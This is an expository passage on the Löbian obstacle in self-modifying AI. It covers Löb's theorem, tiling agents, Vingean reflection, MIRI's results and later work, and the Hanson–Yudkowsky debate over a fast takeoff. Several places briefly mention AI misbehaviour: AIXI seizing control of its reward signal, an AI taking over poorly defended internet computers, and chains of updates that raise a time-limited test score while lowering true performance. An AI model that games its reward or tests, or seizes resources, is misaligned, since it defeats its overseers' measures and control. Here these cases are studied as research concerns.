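Take the pair 3 and 5, which has the right sum but a product of 15. The parent has to rule out the successor writing this pair. The successor would write it only if it found a proof in T that 3 × 5 = 12. But T also proves that 3 × 5 is not 12, so T would contain a contradiction. To rule out the pair, the parent must therefore prove in T that T is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The parent therefore cannot rule out the pair, even though T is in fact consistent and the successor would never write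 it.

In this small example, the parent can easily avoid the problem. It could find 2 and 6 itself and build a successor that writes those two numbers. It could also build one that multiplies each pair and compares the result with 12, because T can prove that a method of multiplication is correct. But the first approach works only if the parent already knows what the successor should do, and the second only if it knows exactly which calculation will check the answer. The main reason to build a smarter successor is to find actions, and ways of checking them, that the parent has not thought of. The parent then has to rely on the general claim that whatever the successor proves is true.

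### Löb's theorem

The German mathematician Martin Löb proved a more general result than Gödel's in 1955. Let φ be any statement that T can express, and write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The arrow means "if … then", so □φ → φ means that if φ has a proof, it is true. Löb showed that T can prove this only for the statements that T proves anyway, though one might expect a good proof system to include it for every φ. If T could prove it for all statements, T would prove all statements, including false ones such as 3 × 5 = 12.

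The proof uses three facts about T:

- If T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement has a proof.
- T can prove the first fact about itself, so it proves □X → □□X for any statement X.
- T can prove that its proofs combine. If there are proofs of "X implies Y" and of X, then there is a proof of Y.

It also uses a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel had found a way to number the sentences of a system like T, so that statements about numbers can serve as statements about sentences. This lets us write a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L has a proof in T, then φ", or □L → φ in symbols.

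Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. The argument runs in six steps.

1. Suppose that L has a proof. Then "□L → φ" has one too, because it is equivalent to L.
2. If L has a proof, there is also a proof that it has one, by the second fact. So □L has a proof.
3. Combining the proofs from steps 1 and 2 gives a proof of φ. All this reasoning can take place inside T, so T proves □L → □φ.
4. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 3, this means that T proves □L → φ.
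5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L. So T has now proved L, and by the first fact it also proves □L.
6. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

The argument applies to any sentence φ. If φ is 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1, or equivalently that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove its own consistency only if it proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

A parent agent that relies on proofs in a formal theory T can't in general approve a successor that also relies on proofs in T, because T can't prove its own soundness. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

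Programmers can't remove the obstacle by adding the soundness of T as a new axiom. The stronger system, T′, proves that T is sound, but the parent now uses T′, so it must prove that T′ is sound to approve a successor like itself. If the programmers instead add an axiom that the enlarged system is itself sound, Löb's theorem applies and the system proves every statement, so an agent using it could justify any action.

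The obstacle is odd because the programmers do trust T. As Fallenstein remarked to Muehlhauser, they would otherwise have given the AI a different system, so it seems that the AI should be able to trust T too. *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, a later LessWrong post, argues that the problem disappears if the agent holds its belief in soundness outside the formal logic.

### How trust runs out

A parent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let T0 be the original system, T1 be T0 with the added axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 be T1 with the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T1 can prove that T0 is sound, so it can approve a successor that uses T0.

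Each generation then has to move down a level. An agent that starts with T3 can approve a successor with T2, which can approve one with T1, which can approve one with T0. The agent with T0 can't approve any successor with the same design, even if the proposed change is as harmless as the earlier ones. It has to stop improving itself or find another way to decide.

Starting higher only delays this. Logicians can define a system that proves every system in the series sound. But an agent using that system has to give its successor a particular level, such as the trillionth, and each later successor must have a lower one. Even in series that continue past infinity, every descending sequence of levels ends after finitely many steps.

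The weaker systems also prove fewer theorems. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows back more and more of them. The player always wins eventually, whatever order the heads are cut in. The usual axioms of arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. If we add the axiom that these axioms prove only truths, the general statement follows. An agent that moved from the stronger system to the weaker one would lose that theorem.

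The countdown may have little practical effect, so it is not a very convincing forecast of what would limit a real machine. A successor with a weaker proof system could still be much faster and better at finding proofs, and few engineering problems depend on theorems like the one about hydras. If an AI will make a billion changes, its designers could start it at the trillionth level, and it would never reach the bottom.

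It is more convincing as evidence that something is missing from the theory. A sensible agent that has approved a million harmless changes should not have to refuse the next one because of a number unrelated to the change. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a way of deciding that would let the design repeat indefinitely. They found technical methods that avoid the countdown, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

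### What the paper does not predict

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff state in the paper that they are not predicting that the Löbian obstacle will stop people from building AI. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky added that the obstacle evidently would not have stopped people who managed to build a Friendly AI, and that they might even solve it as a side effect of other work.

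In the post, he described the model as very far from how a realistic AI would work. The paper uses first-order logic, a formal language that fits a computer chip fairly well but most of the world badly. In this logic, a new fact never overturns a proved conclusion. When an agent reasons with probabilities, a new fact often makes a conclusion less likely, so methods for agents that rely on proof do not carry over directly to agents that weigh evidence.

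Yudkowsky defended using a model so far from real AI systems by comparing it to perfect chess, a comparison MIRI used again in its 2014 agenda. He thought that people who can't solve the paper's simple problems must be far from building a stable self-modifying AI. That does not follow if people can build a stable AI that does not work by proof, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that he could not be certain the comparison held.

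One reader asked why anyone should model a self-improving AI as a theorem prover, when one could equally well model it as the Chinese economy or as a chess program that adjusts how it judges positions. The reader thought there might be ten billion equally likely models, in which case work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. The reader preferred to wait until people had a clearer idea of what advanced AI would look like.

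Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a paper about an economy that builds another economy while keeping its basic prices fixed. He wanted some exact model because people could then identify exactly what it failed to do. His example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Because AIXI was exact, he could state precisely what was wrong with it, such as that it might seize control of its own reward signal. This is a good reason to write a first paper, but it does not answer the reader's objection to spending years on the same model.

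Fallenstein tied her case for the work more closely to takeoff. She told Muehlhauser that waiting to see how advanced AI worked might leave too little time before an intelligence explosion, and she and Soares later made a similar argument in the agenda. She hoped the work would produce insights that would lead to further insights and eventually to a safe design, though she did not expect a future AI to use the results directly.

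She also doubted that having an AI reason with probabilities would remove the obstacle. Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about systems that refer to themselves. Alfred Tarski showed that a powerful formal language can't define which of its own sentences are true, and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide for every program whether it will run forever. Similar arguments rule out simple ways for an agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. These results pose a real problem for designers who want an agent to reason exactly about its own reasoning, but they don't show that a useful AI has to do so.

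### Would a real AI meet the obstacle?

Steinhardt pressed this question in the comments on Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. Muehlhauser had argued that theorists often make discoveries long after they have the necessary tools. One of his examples was a 2013 result by Christiano about a logic that can assign probabilities to statements about itself. Steinhardt, who had published work on verifying systems that behave partly at random, thought that MIRI had oversold this result and that concern about Löb's theorem came from not thinking concretely enough.

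He gave two reasons. People predict their own future behaviour without running into the obstacle, and he had seen no argument that AI would be different. Computer scientists also routinely prove facts about programs, even though no general method can do this for every program.

Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of his result but thought Steinhardt had missed the point. Nobody had a formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality." He suggested that if people can reason this way, there is something interesting about it that nobody yet understands. Muehlhauser also quoted him as denying that anyone expected the world to end because an AI could not handle the obstacle. Christiano valued the problem because existing techniques could not solve it and researchers could state it precisely.

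Fallenstein answered the point about people by imagining a software copy of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. She expected the copy either to fail, by ending up with different values or ceasing to work, or to realise how much confidence each change required and refuse to make most of them. The only way she knew for a person to become confident enough was to write formal proofs and have a computer check them.

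Muehlhauser had made a similar point in the earlier interview. His move from fundamentalist Christianity to a scientific view of the world changed how he judged evidence but, as far as anyone knows, not the basic learning algorithms in his brain. Fallenstein added that people may take up or abandon environmentalism, but they don't come to believe that morality requires all everyday tools to be triangular. A mind that redesigned its own architecture might change that strangely.

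These examples show that ordinary human life is a poor test of extensive self-modification, but they don't show that only proof would work. Fallenstein's prediction about the copied brain depends on the compounding argument, which assumes that the errors are largely independent and that the copy can't reverse them. A careful copy might keep its old versions running and let them restore it if its values began to change.

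The second example annoyed Fallenstein, who called it "pretty terrible". The halting problem and related theorems show that no method works for all programs, but everyone in the field knows that methods can work for many useful ones. MIRI argued that Löb's theorem directly blocks one very natural step, in which the parent infers that a successor's proofs are reliable. It was not arguing that an AI could never verify any program because it could not verify every program. Another commenter, who worked on the theory of programming languages, objected that undecidable problems do come up in practice. Researchers deal with them by designing languages and methods in which they can't occur.

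Steinhardt proposed that an AI could do much the same, replacing the part of its program that chooses actions only with versions it can verify. To check a new version, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, and record that one group leads to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. The resulting map includes every possible transition and some impossible ones. If it contains no path to a bad group, the new program can't reach a bad state. The AI would have to reject some safe programs that it couldn't verify this way, but Steinhardt did not think this would hold it back much.

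He also suggested that the AI could require a proof of safety for every change. Fallenstein replied that MIRI had started with this idea. The designer of such an AI will argue that it is safe because it makes only changes it has proved safe, and that whatever it proves is true. The AI needs to use the same argument about its successor, but Löb's theorem obstructs this.

Fallenstein asked readers to imagine a long series of AIs, each built by the one before. People can't examine the millionth AI's design in advance, because the AI before it, which is much smarter than they are, will design it. People can trust the millionth AI only through a general argument that the 999,999th builds only safe AIs because the 999,998th built it to do so, and so on back to the first. The first AI can't foresee the later designs either, so it needs the same argument.

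Steinhardt's method avoids the obstacle if the successor has a known design and does not build something with an unknown design. Otherwise, his map of states would have to cover whatever the successor might build, or the check would have to forbid it from building anything without another outside check. Outside checks are practical if new versions arrive every few months and people or trusted older systems have time to examine them. They are much less practical if an AI goes through thousands of versions in a day, so the importance of the Löbian obstacle depends partly on whether the hard takeoff MIRI expected happens.

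Steinhardt's main objection was that MIRI's argument was very abstract and that he had never seen a concrete case that supported it. The cases he knew from his own work on AI and verification counted against it. Fallenstein could offer mathematical models of agents that run into the obstacle, but not a realistic AI that does. She said she could not write one down because she could not write down any general AI that operates in the real world.

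## Vingean reflection and the results that followed

Fallenstein had argued that people could trust the millionth AI in a series only through a general argument, because neither they nor the first AI could foresee its design. In January 2015 she and Soares examined this kind of reasoning in "Vingean Reflection", one of the papers supporting MIRI's agenda. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who stressed in 1993 how hard it would be for people to predict a smarter-than-human machine.

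### The Vingean principle

If a parent AI could predict what its successor would do in every situation, it could take those actions itself and would already be as smart as the successor. A parent that builds a smarter successor must therefore judge it by general facts about how it works. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle.

Yudkowsky's article *Vingean reflection* illustrates the idea with Deep Blue. The programmers could not predict the machine's moves against Garry Kasparov. If they could have, they could have played world-class chess themselves. But they knew how it searched the game tree, so they had good reason to believe its moves would be aimed at winning.

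Fallenstein and Soares point out that standard decision theory does not allow for this kind of belief. Its usual method, backward induction, starts from the last decision an agent might face and works back to the first, finding the best action in every possible situation. An idealised model can ignore how much computation this takes, but an agent that has worked out its whole future at the first step has nothing to gain by becoming smarter, so the model leaves out what Fallenstein and Soares wanted to study.

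Fallenstein and Soares tie the problem to an intelligence explosion, in which an agent becomes superintelligent by repeatedly modifying itself. The final system's behaviour would depend on how well the first agent had reasoned about smarter agents. They grant that this is no special worry if the first agent reasons at least as well as a team of human AI researchers in every domain. They are concerned about an agent that people know to reason well only in most cases, and think it would be prudent to check that self-modification is one of those cases.

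The principle itself does not depend on speed, since engineers who build a smarter machine over twenty years can't predict all its actions either.

MIRI's *New report*, which announced the paper, concedes that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares used proofs because they had no better model of abstract reasoning. A proof can establish, for example, that a program sorts every list correctly without anyone running the program. Existing theories of logical uncertainty could not yet handle reasoning about smarter successors. Engineers also already used theorem provers when they needed very high confidence in software.

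### The procrastination paradox

The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent from trusting a successor that uses the same proof system. Trying to remove it by letting the agent assume that whatever its successor proves is true would create a new problem. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains what would go wrong, using an example that Yudkowsky devised in 2013.

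An agent wants to press a button at some point and does not care when. Each day it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, the same program faces the same choice the next day. It waits only if it can prove that the button will still get pressed.

1. If it waits, then on Tuesday it will either press the button or have a proof that a later press will happen.
2. Whatever it proves on Tuesday will be true.
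3. So the press will happen either way, and it can wait.

On Tuesday the agent reasons the same way and waits again. It never presses the button, although it proves every day that it will do so later.

An agent that relies on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't take the second step, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button on Monday. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle also protects such an agent from procrastinating, so a good solution has to remove the obstacle without bringing the paradox back. This is hard even without proofs. Christiano's 2013 probabilistic logic was partly an attempt to get around the obstacle, but Fallenstein showed in 2014 that it suffers from almost the same paradox.

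The paradox arises only if the agent has unlimited time and loses nothing by waiting. If the deadline is Friday, an agent that has waited until Friday can't leave the button to a later self, so it presses it. If the value of pressing falls by 1% each day, pressing today is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.99, so the agent presses at once. A real machine is therefore unlikely to put off a task forever for this reason. The paradox is more useful as a test of proposed proof systems, because a system that fails it has proved something false.

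### Partial solutions in formal logic

In the simplest solution, each successor uses a weaker proof system than its parent, until the series runs out. In 2013, Fallenstein constructed a sequence of sound systems, T0, T1, T2 and so on, in which each system can prove that the next is right about a certain class of statements. Because the sequence has no end, an agent can approve successors indefinitely.

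The class consists of statements that something holds in every case on an infinite list, where a computer could check each case. "The AI does not destroy the world in its first n steps, for any n" is such a statement if a computer could in principle simulate the world. "The agent presses the button at some point" is not, because no finite check could prove it false. The agent can therefore trust its successors to avoid a disaster, but not to eventually achieve something.

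Fallenstein and Soares extended this to agents that collect rewards and give later ones less weight. Suppose each day's reward is between 0 and 1 and counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before. All the rewards together are worth at most 10, and those after the first fifty days at most about 0.05. To show that plan A is at least as good as plan B, the agent proves that A's rewards up to any day, plus the most A could still earn, are never less than B's rewards up to any day. A computer can check each of these comparisons, so the claim belongs to the class the sequence covers.

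Their agent has a clever but untrusted part that suggests actions and a simple part that checks proofs. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that the action is at least as good as a default, such as doing nothing. They showed that, under some assumptions about the environment, the agent can approve small changes to itself that leave this arrangement in place. Engineers who wanted to build such an agent would still have to define the value of every action in the language of set theory, and find a program that could suggest good actions and prove that they are good.

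They could not extend the result to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is strictly better than carrying on as it is. The machine can't prove that its own proof system is consistent, and an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that the best possible plan is worth adopting. It therefore can't rule out that carrying on would lead it to the best plan by luck, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

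Another of Fallenstein's schemes, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent in the series use the same proof system. The system refers to an unspecified whole number, κ. Before it acts, an agent must prove that nothing bad will happen for the next κ steps. It can't prove any upper limit on κ, so it can't meet this requirement by planning only for a short period.

The system has an axiom that if κ is above 0, whatever it proves about κ is also true of κ − 1. This is weaker than an axiom that everything it proves is true. Suppose a parent wants to build a successor with the same rule. The successor starts one step later and will prove its actions safe for κ steps, from which the parent can infer that they are safe for κ − 1. The parent checks the first step itself, which brings the total to the κ steps its own rule requires.

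People outside the system can see why this is sound. When κ is 0, the weaker axiom claims nothing, so the system proves only true statements. That makes the axiom true when κ is 1, then when κ is 2, and so on. The scheme also avoids procrastination. An agent that must press the button within κ steps can't prove that κ is above 0, so it can't justify waiting. But no agent in the series can prove that its successors are safe for every number of steps, though people outside the system can.

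Other writers have changed the logic itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that most standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express sentences about themselves, and offers two that do not. These two logics describe what an agent can consistently believe, so a designer would still have to add a rule for choosing actions and successors.

### Reflection in a theorem prover

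All these results were theoretical. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Fallenstein worried that theory alone would give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lay. She therefore worked with Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge, to make the theorem prover HOL4 reason about itself. HOL4 checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL) and already contained a formal copy of its own logic, called "inner HOL".

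Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, wanted the prover to accept a statement once it knew that inner HOL had a proof of it. Their method has three parts:

1. Kumar and other colleagues had already proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all its models, meaning all the interpretations of its symbols that satisfy its axioms.
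2. Fallenstein and Kumar built a particular model in which the inner version of a statement means the same as the outer one. Their software proves this match for each expression it needs, such as "the number after x".
3. A statement with a proof in inner HOL is therefore true in this model, and so it is true outside as well.

Because of Gödel's theorem, such a result requires an extra assumption. The researchers assumed that there is a set large enough to contain a model of the whole logic, and they tried to keep this assumption equivalent to one that set theorists often study. It justifies trusting the inner logic from within the outer one, but it can't be used again within the inner logic to justify trusting a further copy. For systems that replace themselves repeatedly, the researchers assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets and implemented model polymorphism, which is related to the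 scheme with κ.

This software worked, but it did not include an agent. The next step was to build a toy agent in Botworld, a simple simulated world. In a 2016 reply to a reviewer, available on Open Philanthropy's website, MIRI described the project as "slow going" because of rough edges in HOL. By the time Creighton interviewed him for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019), Kumar considered the project a massive undertaking. His team had built much of the groundwork and had a better idea of what a prototype would take.

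### From proof to probability

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, noted that results on Vingean reflection covered only limited kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any action good enough to pass a threshold. An agent that wants the best action must weigh uncertain outcomes. If it can't predict its successor, it must also be uncertain about what a program will do even when it knows the program's code.

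Garrabrant and four colleagues had published a theory of such uncertainty, *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes longer. We can think of each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

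Such a reasoner comes to trust its future beliefs. Its estimate of a quantity today matches the estimate it expects to make later. If it supposes that tomorrow it will give a statement a probability above about 90%, then under that supposition it gives the statement a probability of about 90% or more today.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the self-trust theorem gives a logical inductor only limited-precision access to its future beliefs. Exact access would conflict with full trust for a sentence such as "tomorrow the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the inductor knew that tomorrow's probability would be exactly 50%, the sentence would be false, but full trust would require it to believe the sentence at 50%. Still, logical induction provides a form of self-trust that the proof-based agents lacked, though its guarantees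 apply in the long run and a logical inductor does not choose actions.

The writer Diffractor tried to turn logical inductors into tiling agents in two 2018 posts listed in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* index. The June post describes an agent that chooses between two actions each turn. In the long run, it no longer expects to gain by letting another efficient algorithm choose for it over a fixed number of turns.

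Diffractor acknowledged weaknesses in this theorem. The agent must be able to work out in advance what the other algorithm will do, so the theorem does not cover successors as smart as the agent, which are the ones the Vingean principle concerns. The number of turns can't grow as the agent learns. For example, a swimmer may know that steady swimming would bring them to a distant island but stay on land because they can't be sure they would keep going at every stroke. The agent also learns nothing about actions it never takes, which usually include rewriting its own code.

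### Payor's small result

In 2025 James Payor returned to using proofs, working on a puzzle from the LessWrong post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. In the puzzle, someone either offers a program X some chocolate or shows it the code of another program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes to chocolate, every successor they accept does too, and so on.

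X could win by refusing all successors, but then it could never improve. It could accept only exact copies of itself, but then it would reject a copy with one harmless change. If it accepts every program it can prove to be a winner, the Löbian obstacle makes it reject itself.

In the post's solution, X accepts Y if X can prove that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X says yes to chocolate, so it can't lose at the first step. Any Y it accepts therefore can't lose at the first step either, so X can't lose at the second step, and so on. This argument assumes that X's proof system is sound, but X never has to prove that.

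*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) proposes instead that the program prove that a safety proof will exist later, rather than prove safety directly. The parent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model could already show that its successor would have such proofs, and the only step it couldn't make was inferring that they were true. Payor's rule doesn't require that inference and relies instead on the trust of the people who chose the proof system. Payor notes that someone had suggested the idea thirteen years earlier. The puzzle in the original post gives X an oracle that can tell whether any statement has a proof, which no computer can do in general. A program for the real world would also need a definition of safety to replace the puzzle's chocolate.

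### "Understanding Trust" and its assumptions

Demski left MIRI in 2024 and continued to work on tiling. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent tiles if it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The result concerns stability, so a tiling agent with harmful goals would keep those too.

Ordinary decision theories fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, an ordinary agent sees only a loss of $10 and refuses, so before the flip it would want to rewrite itself to pay. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by choosing the action that the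 agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a response to every possible observation at the start. The proof that it tiles is short. Any plan that includes self-modification leads to the same behaviour as some plan without it, so if rewards depend only on behaviour, the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. But Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since an agent that has chosen all its responses in advance never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

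UDT 1.0 makes each choice only when it comes up, which is closer to what the Vingean principle requires. The main theorem shows that UDT 1.0 tiles under five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each modification fixes the agent's response to one other observation and can't force further modifications |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a later action by modification is worth the same as taking that action anyway |
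| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects its best later choice to be worth as much as the best specific option, before it knows which option that is |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that looks best alone is also best in combination with its present choice |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though not what it will choose |

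Action Coordination excludes cases like the following. An agent must choose red or green twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, choosing red has an expected value of $4 and choosing green only $2. It may then choose red twice, though it would earn more if it rewrote itself to choose green both times.

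Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also describe their proofs as sketches.

They would like to replace the perfect self-knowledge with logical induction, but it does not yet work with UDT. An updateless agent acts on what it would have wanted at the start, when a logical inductor's beliefs can be almost anything. Its later "observations" also include everything it has come to believe by thinking, and a full description of those beliefs is a sentence too long for the inductor to have assigned it a probability.

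### Results of 2026

A 2026 working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the strongest assumption. Its agent estimates the values of actions and learns from the rewards it gets. The note proves that the agent's preference for modifying itself shrinks to zero on average in the long run, if its choices affect one another only in certain ways. Another version of the proof drops that condition but requires the agent to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, at a decreasing rate.

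The average can tend to zero even if the agent never stops making mistakes. For example, an agent that wrongly prefers a modification at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on does so 1,000 times in its first million steps. If one of those modifications is fatal, a low average doesn't prevent the harm, which is why MIRI had wanted reliability at every step. Trying every action is also dangerous when one of them can't be undone. The proof covers modifications within a single learning system, but a successor that learns separately remains an open problem.

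*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the Löbian obstacle by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. A successor could meet that requirement and go wrong after the period ends. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that this can happen repeatedly by constructing a chain of updates in which every step raises the score on a time-limited test but lowers the true score.

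They also prove that no automatic check that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Suppose the present program fails a task, and a proposed replacement contains a copy of the check and runs it on itself. The replacement then fails the task if the check accepts it and succeeds if the check rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. This does not rule out tiling agents, which can reject some good successors as long as they accept no bad ones.

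Harvard computer scientist Nada Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) describes the closest thing to a working system, an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can rewrite its own rules while running. A person or a language model can propose a change, but the interpreter adopts it only with a proof, checked by the theorem prover Lean, that the change extends the old rules without overturning them. One accepted change lets a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The interpreter rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

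Even the rules for accepting changes can change, subject to a check one level up. But Lean's small proof-checking program stays fixed, so the interpreter never has to verify a replacement for the checker it relies on, the step where Löb's theorem would cause trouble. The proofs also cover only how the interpreter runs programs. An AI that acts in the world would need a comparable definition of which changes to itself are acceptable, which Amin's example doesn't need.

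## The case for gradual growth and learning from weaker systems

The Löbian obstacle matters most if a machine changes itself faster than people can check each version, and many of MIRI's critics did not expect that. Hanson argued from 2008 onward that no single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Christiano argued that before anyone built a very powerful AI, somebody would build and use a slightly weaker one that people could learn from. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought people could use and test AI as a tool before letting it act on its own.

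### The company that improves its own tools

Hanson began the 2008 debate with a thought experiment, which appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. A company called UberTool asks a venture capitalist for money. It has found a set of tools in which A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, repeating this until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

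UberTool's plan resembles Yudkowsky's self-improving AI, with tools and staff in place of code. Hanson granted that self-improvement loops exist and that a short loop with strong links can produce a burst of improvement, but he thought the bursts usually ran out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

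His real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would improve one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

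Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually accumulate across a large community of people who make and use the tools.

Yudkowsky replied that a takeover would require an innovation on the scale of animal or human brains, larger even than farming. He thought human brains had succeeded where Engelbart failed because their output did more to increase their own ability. Hanson did not see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than people with tools.

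Engelbart's tools saved his engineers time, but the engineers still did all the thinking. His failure is good evidence that a head start in tools is not enough, but weaker evidence about a machine that does the research itself.

### Growth across a whole economy

Hanson's broader argument came from economic history. He divides the human past into eras of fairly steady growth, each much faster than the one before. His rough figures are as follows.

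| Era | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years |
| Industry | 15 years |

Growth became about 280 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. If AI brought another jump of similar size, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. He expected this growth to involve many firms and machines trading with one another, as it had in the industrial era.

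Hanson also thought that the first to adopt an innovation had gained less of an advantage with each successive one. The earliest form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, while the first farmers and the first industrialists got ahead by much less. He attributed the decline mainly to information leaking more easily, which let competitors copy the leader, especially where they used shared standards. When firms bought parts and services from one another, the winner's suppliers also shared in its gains.

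Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on Hanson's list and added some of his own. One was that competitors vary more if they have very different designs, as an AI and a human firm would. Another was that an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could also defend them against other AIs, whereas any number of firms can use the same good idea unless a patent prevents it. The two men therefore largely agreed on what would let one project dominate, but disagreed about whether AI would have those features. In his post "Setting the Stage", Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 10%.

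They debated again in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson wrote afterward that the key issue was the size and power of the undiscovered insights into thinking in general. If a few of them would make a mind much better at everything, the first team to find one might gain a large lead over the others.

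### Many modules and no master key

Hanson did not expect insights of that kind. In 2008 he sided with Lenat, who had concluded from EURISKO that an AI's knowledge mattered more than the cleverness of its design. Hanson titled one post "I Heart Cyc" after Lenat's store of common knowledge. He returned to the question in 2014 in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a post he wrote after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

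Hanson describes intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. People do these tasks with a brain full of specialised modules that evolution has refined. Computers also combine modules, which programmers write, sell and adapt. A system that could do most kinds of mental work well would probably need thousands of good modules. To become much better at innovation in general, it would need much better versions of thousands of them, and Hanson thought this was far too much for a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets.

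He accepted that better software helps people write better software, but this feedback would also help everyone outside the project. A project that employs a thousandth of the world's software developers would have to make each of them about a thousand times as productive just to match the output of the rest. If it kept its improvements secret, competitors could not build on them, but it would lose the revenue from selling them.

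Hanson said that people who expect one project to invent superintelligence are like someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square while everyone bows. Real industry took thousands of inventions and exists in thousands of places.

He also drew on his nine years as an AI researcher, which had ended two decades earlier. In those nine years he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures, meaning overall system designs, make a huge difference. Getting many details right mattered more. He made an exception for emulations of human brains. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, so the first working one might bring a sudden gain.

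A reader of the 2014 post objected that the fastest changes come from asking a new question, not from building more modules, citing Ignaz Semmelweis, who cut deaths in a maternity ward by having doctors wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean, who made the metal container the unit of shipping. But most doctors rejected handwashing during Semmelweis's lifetime, and containers took decades to spread because ports, ships and trucks had to change. Both cases suggest that the rest of the world can slow the spread of a good idea.

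In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson writes that the chance of a local explosion is above zero. He asks believers to collect data on software projects, to see whether AI programs bring unusually large gains in single steps, which he calls "lumpy" progress. In a later conversation with AI Impacts, he said that academic progress, measured by how often people cite each paper, was not lumpy in any field.

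### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

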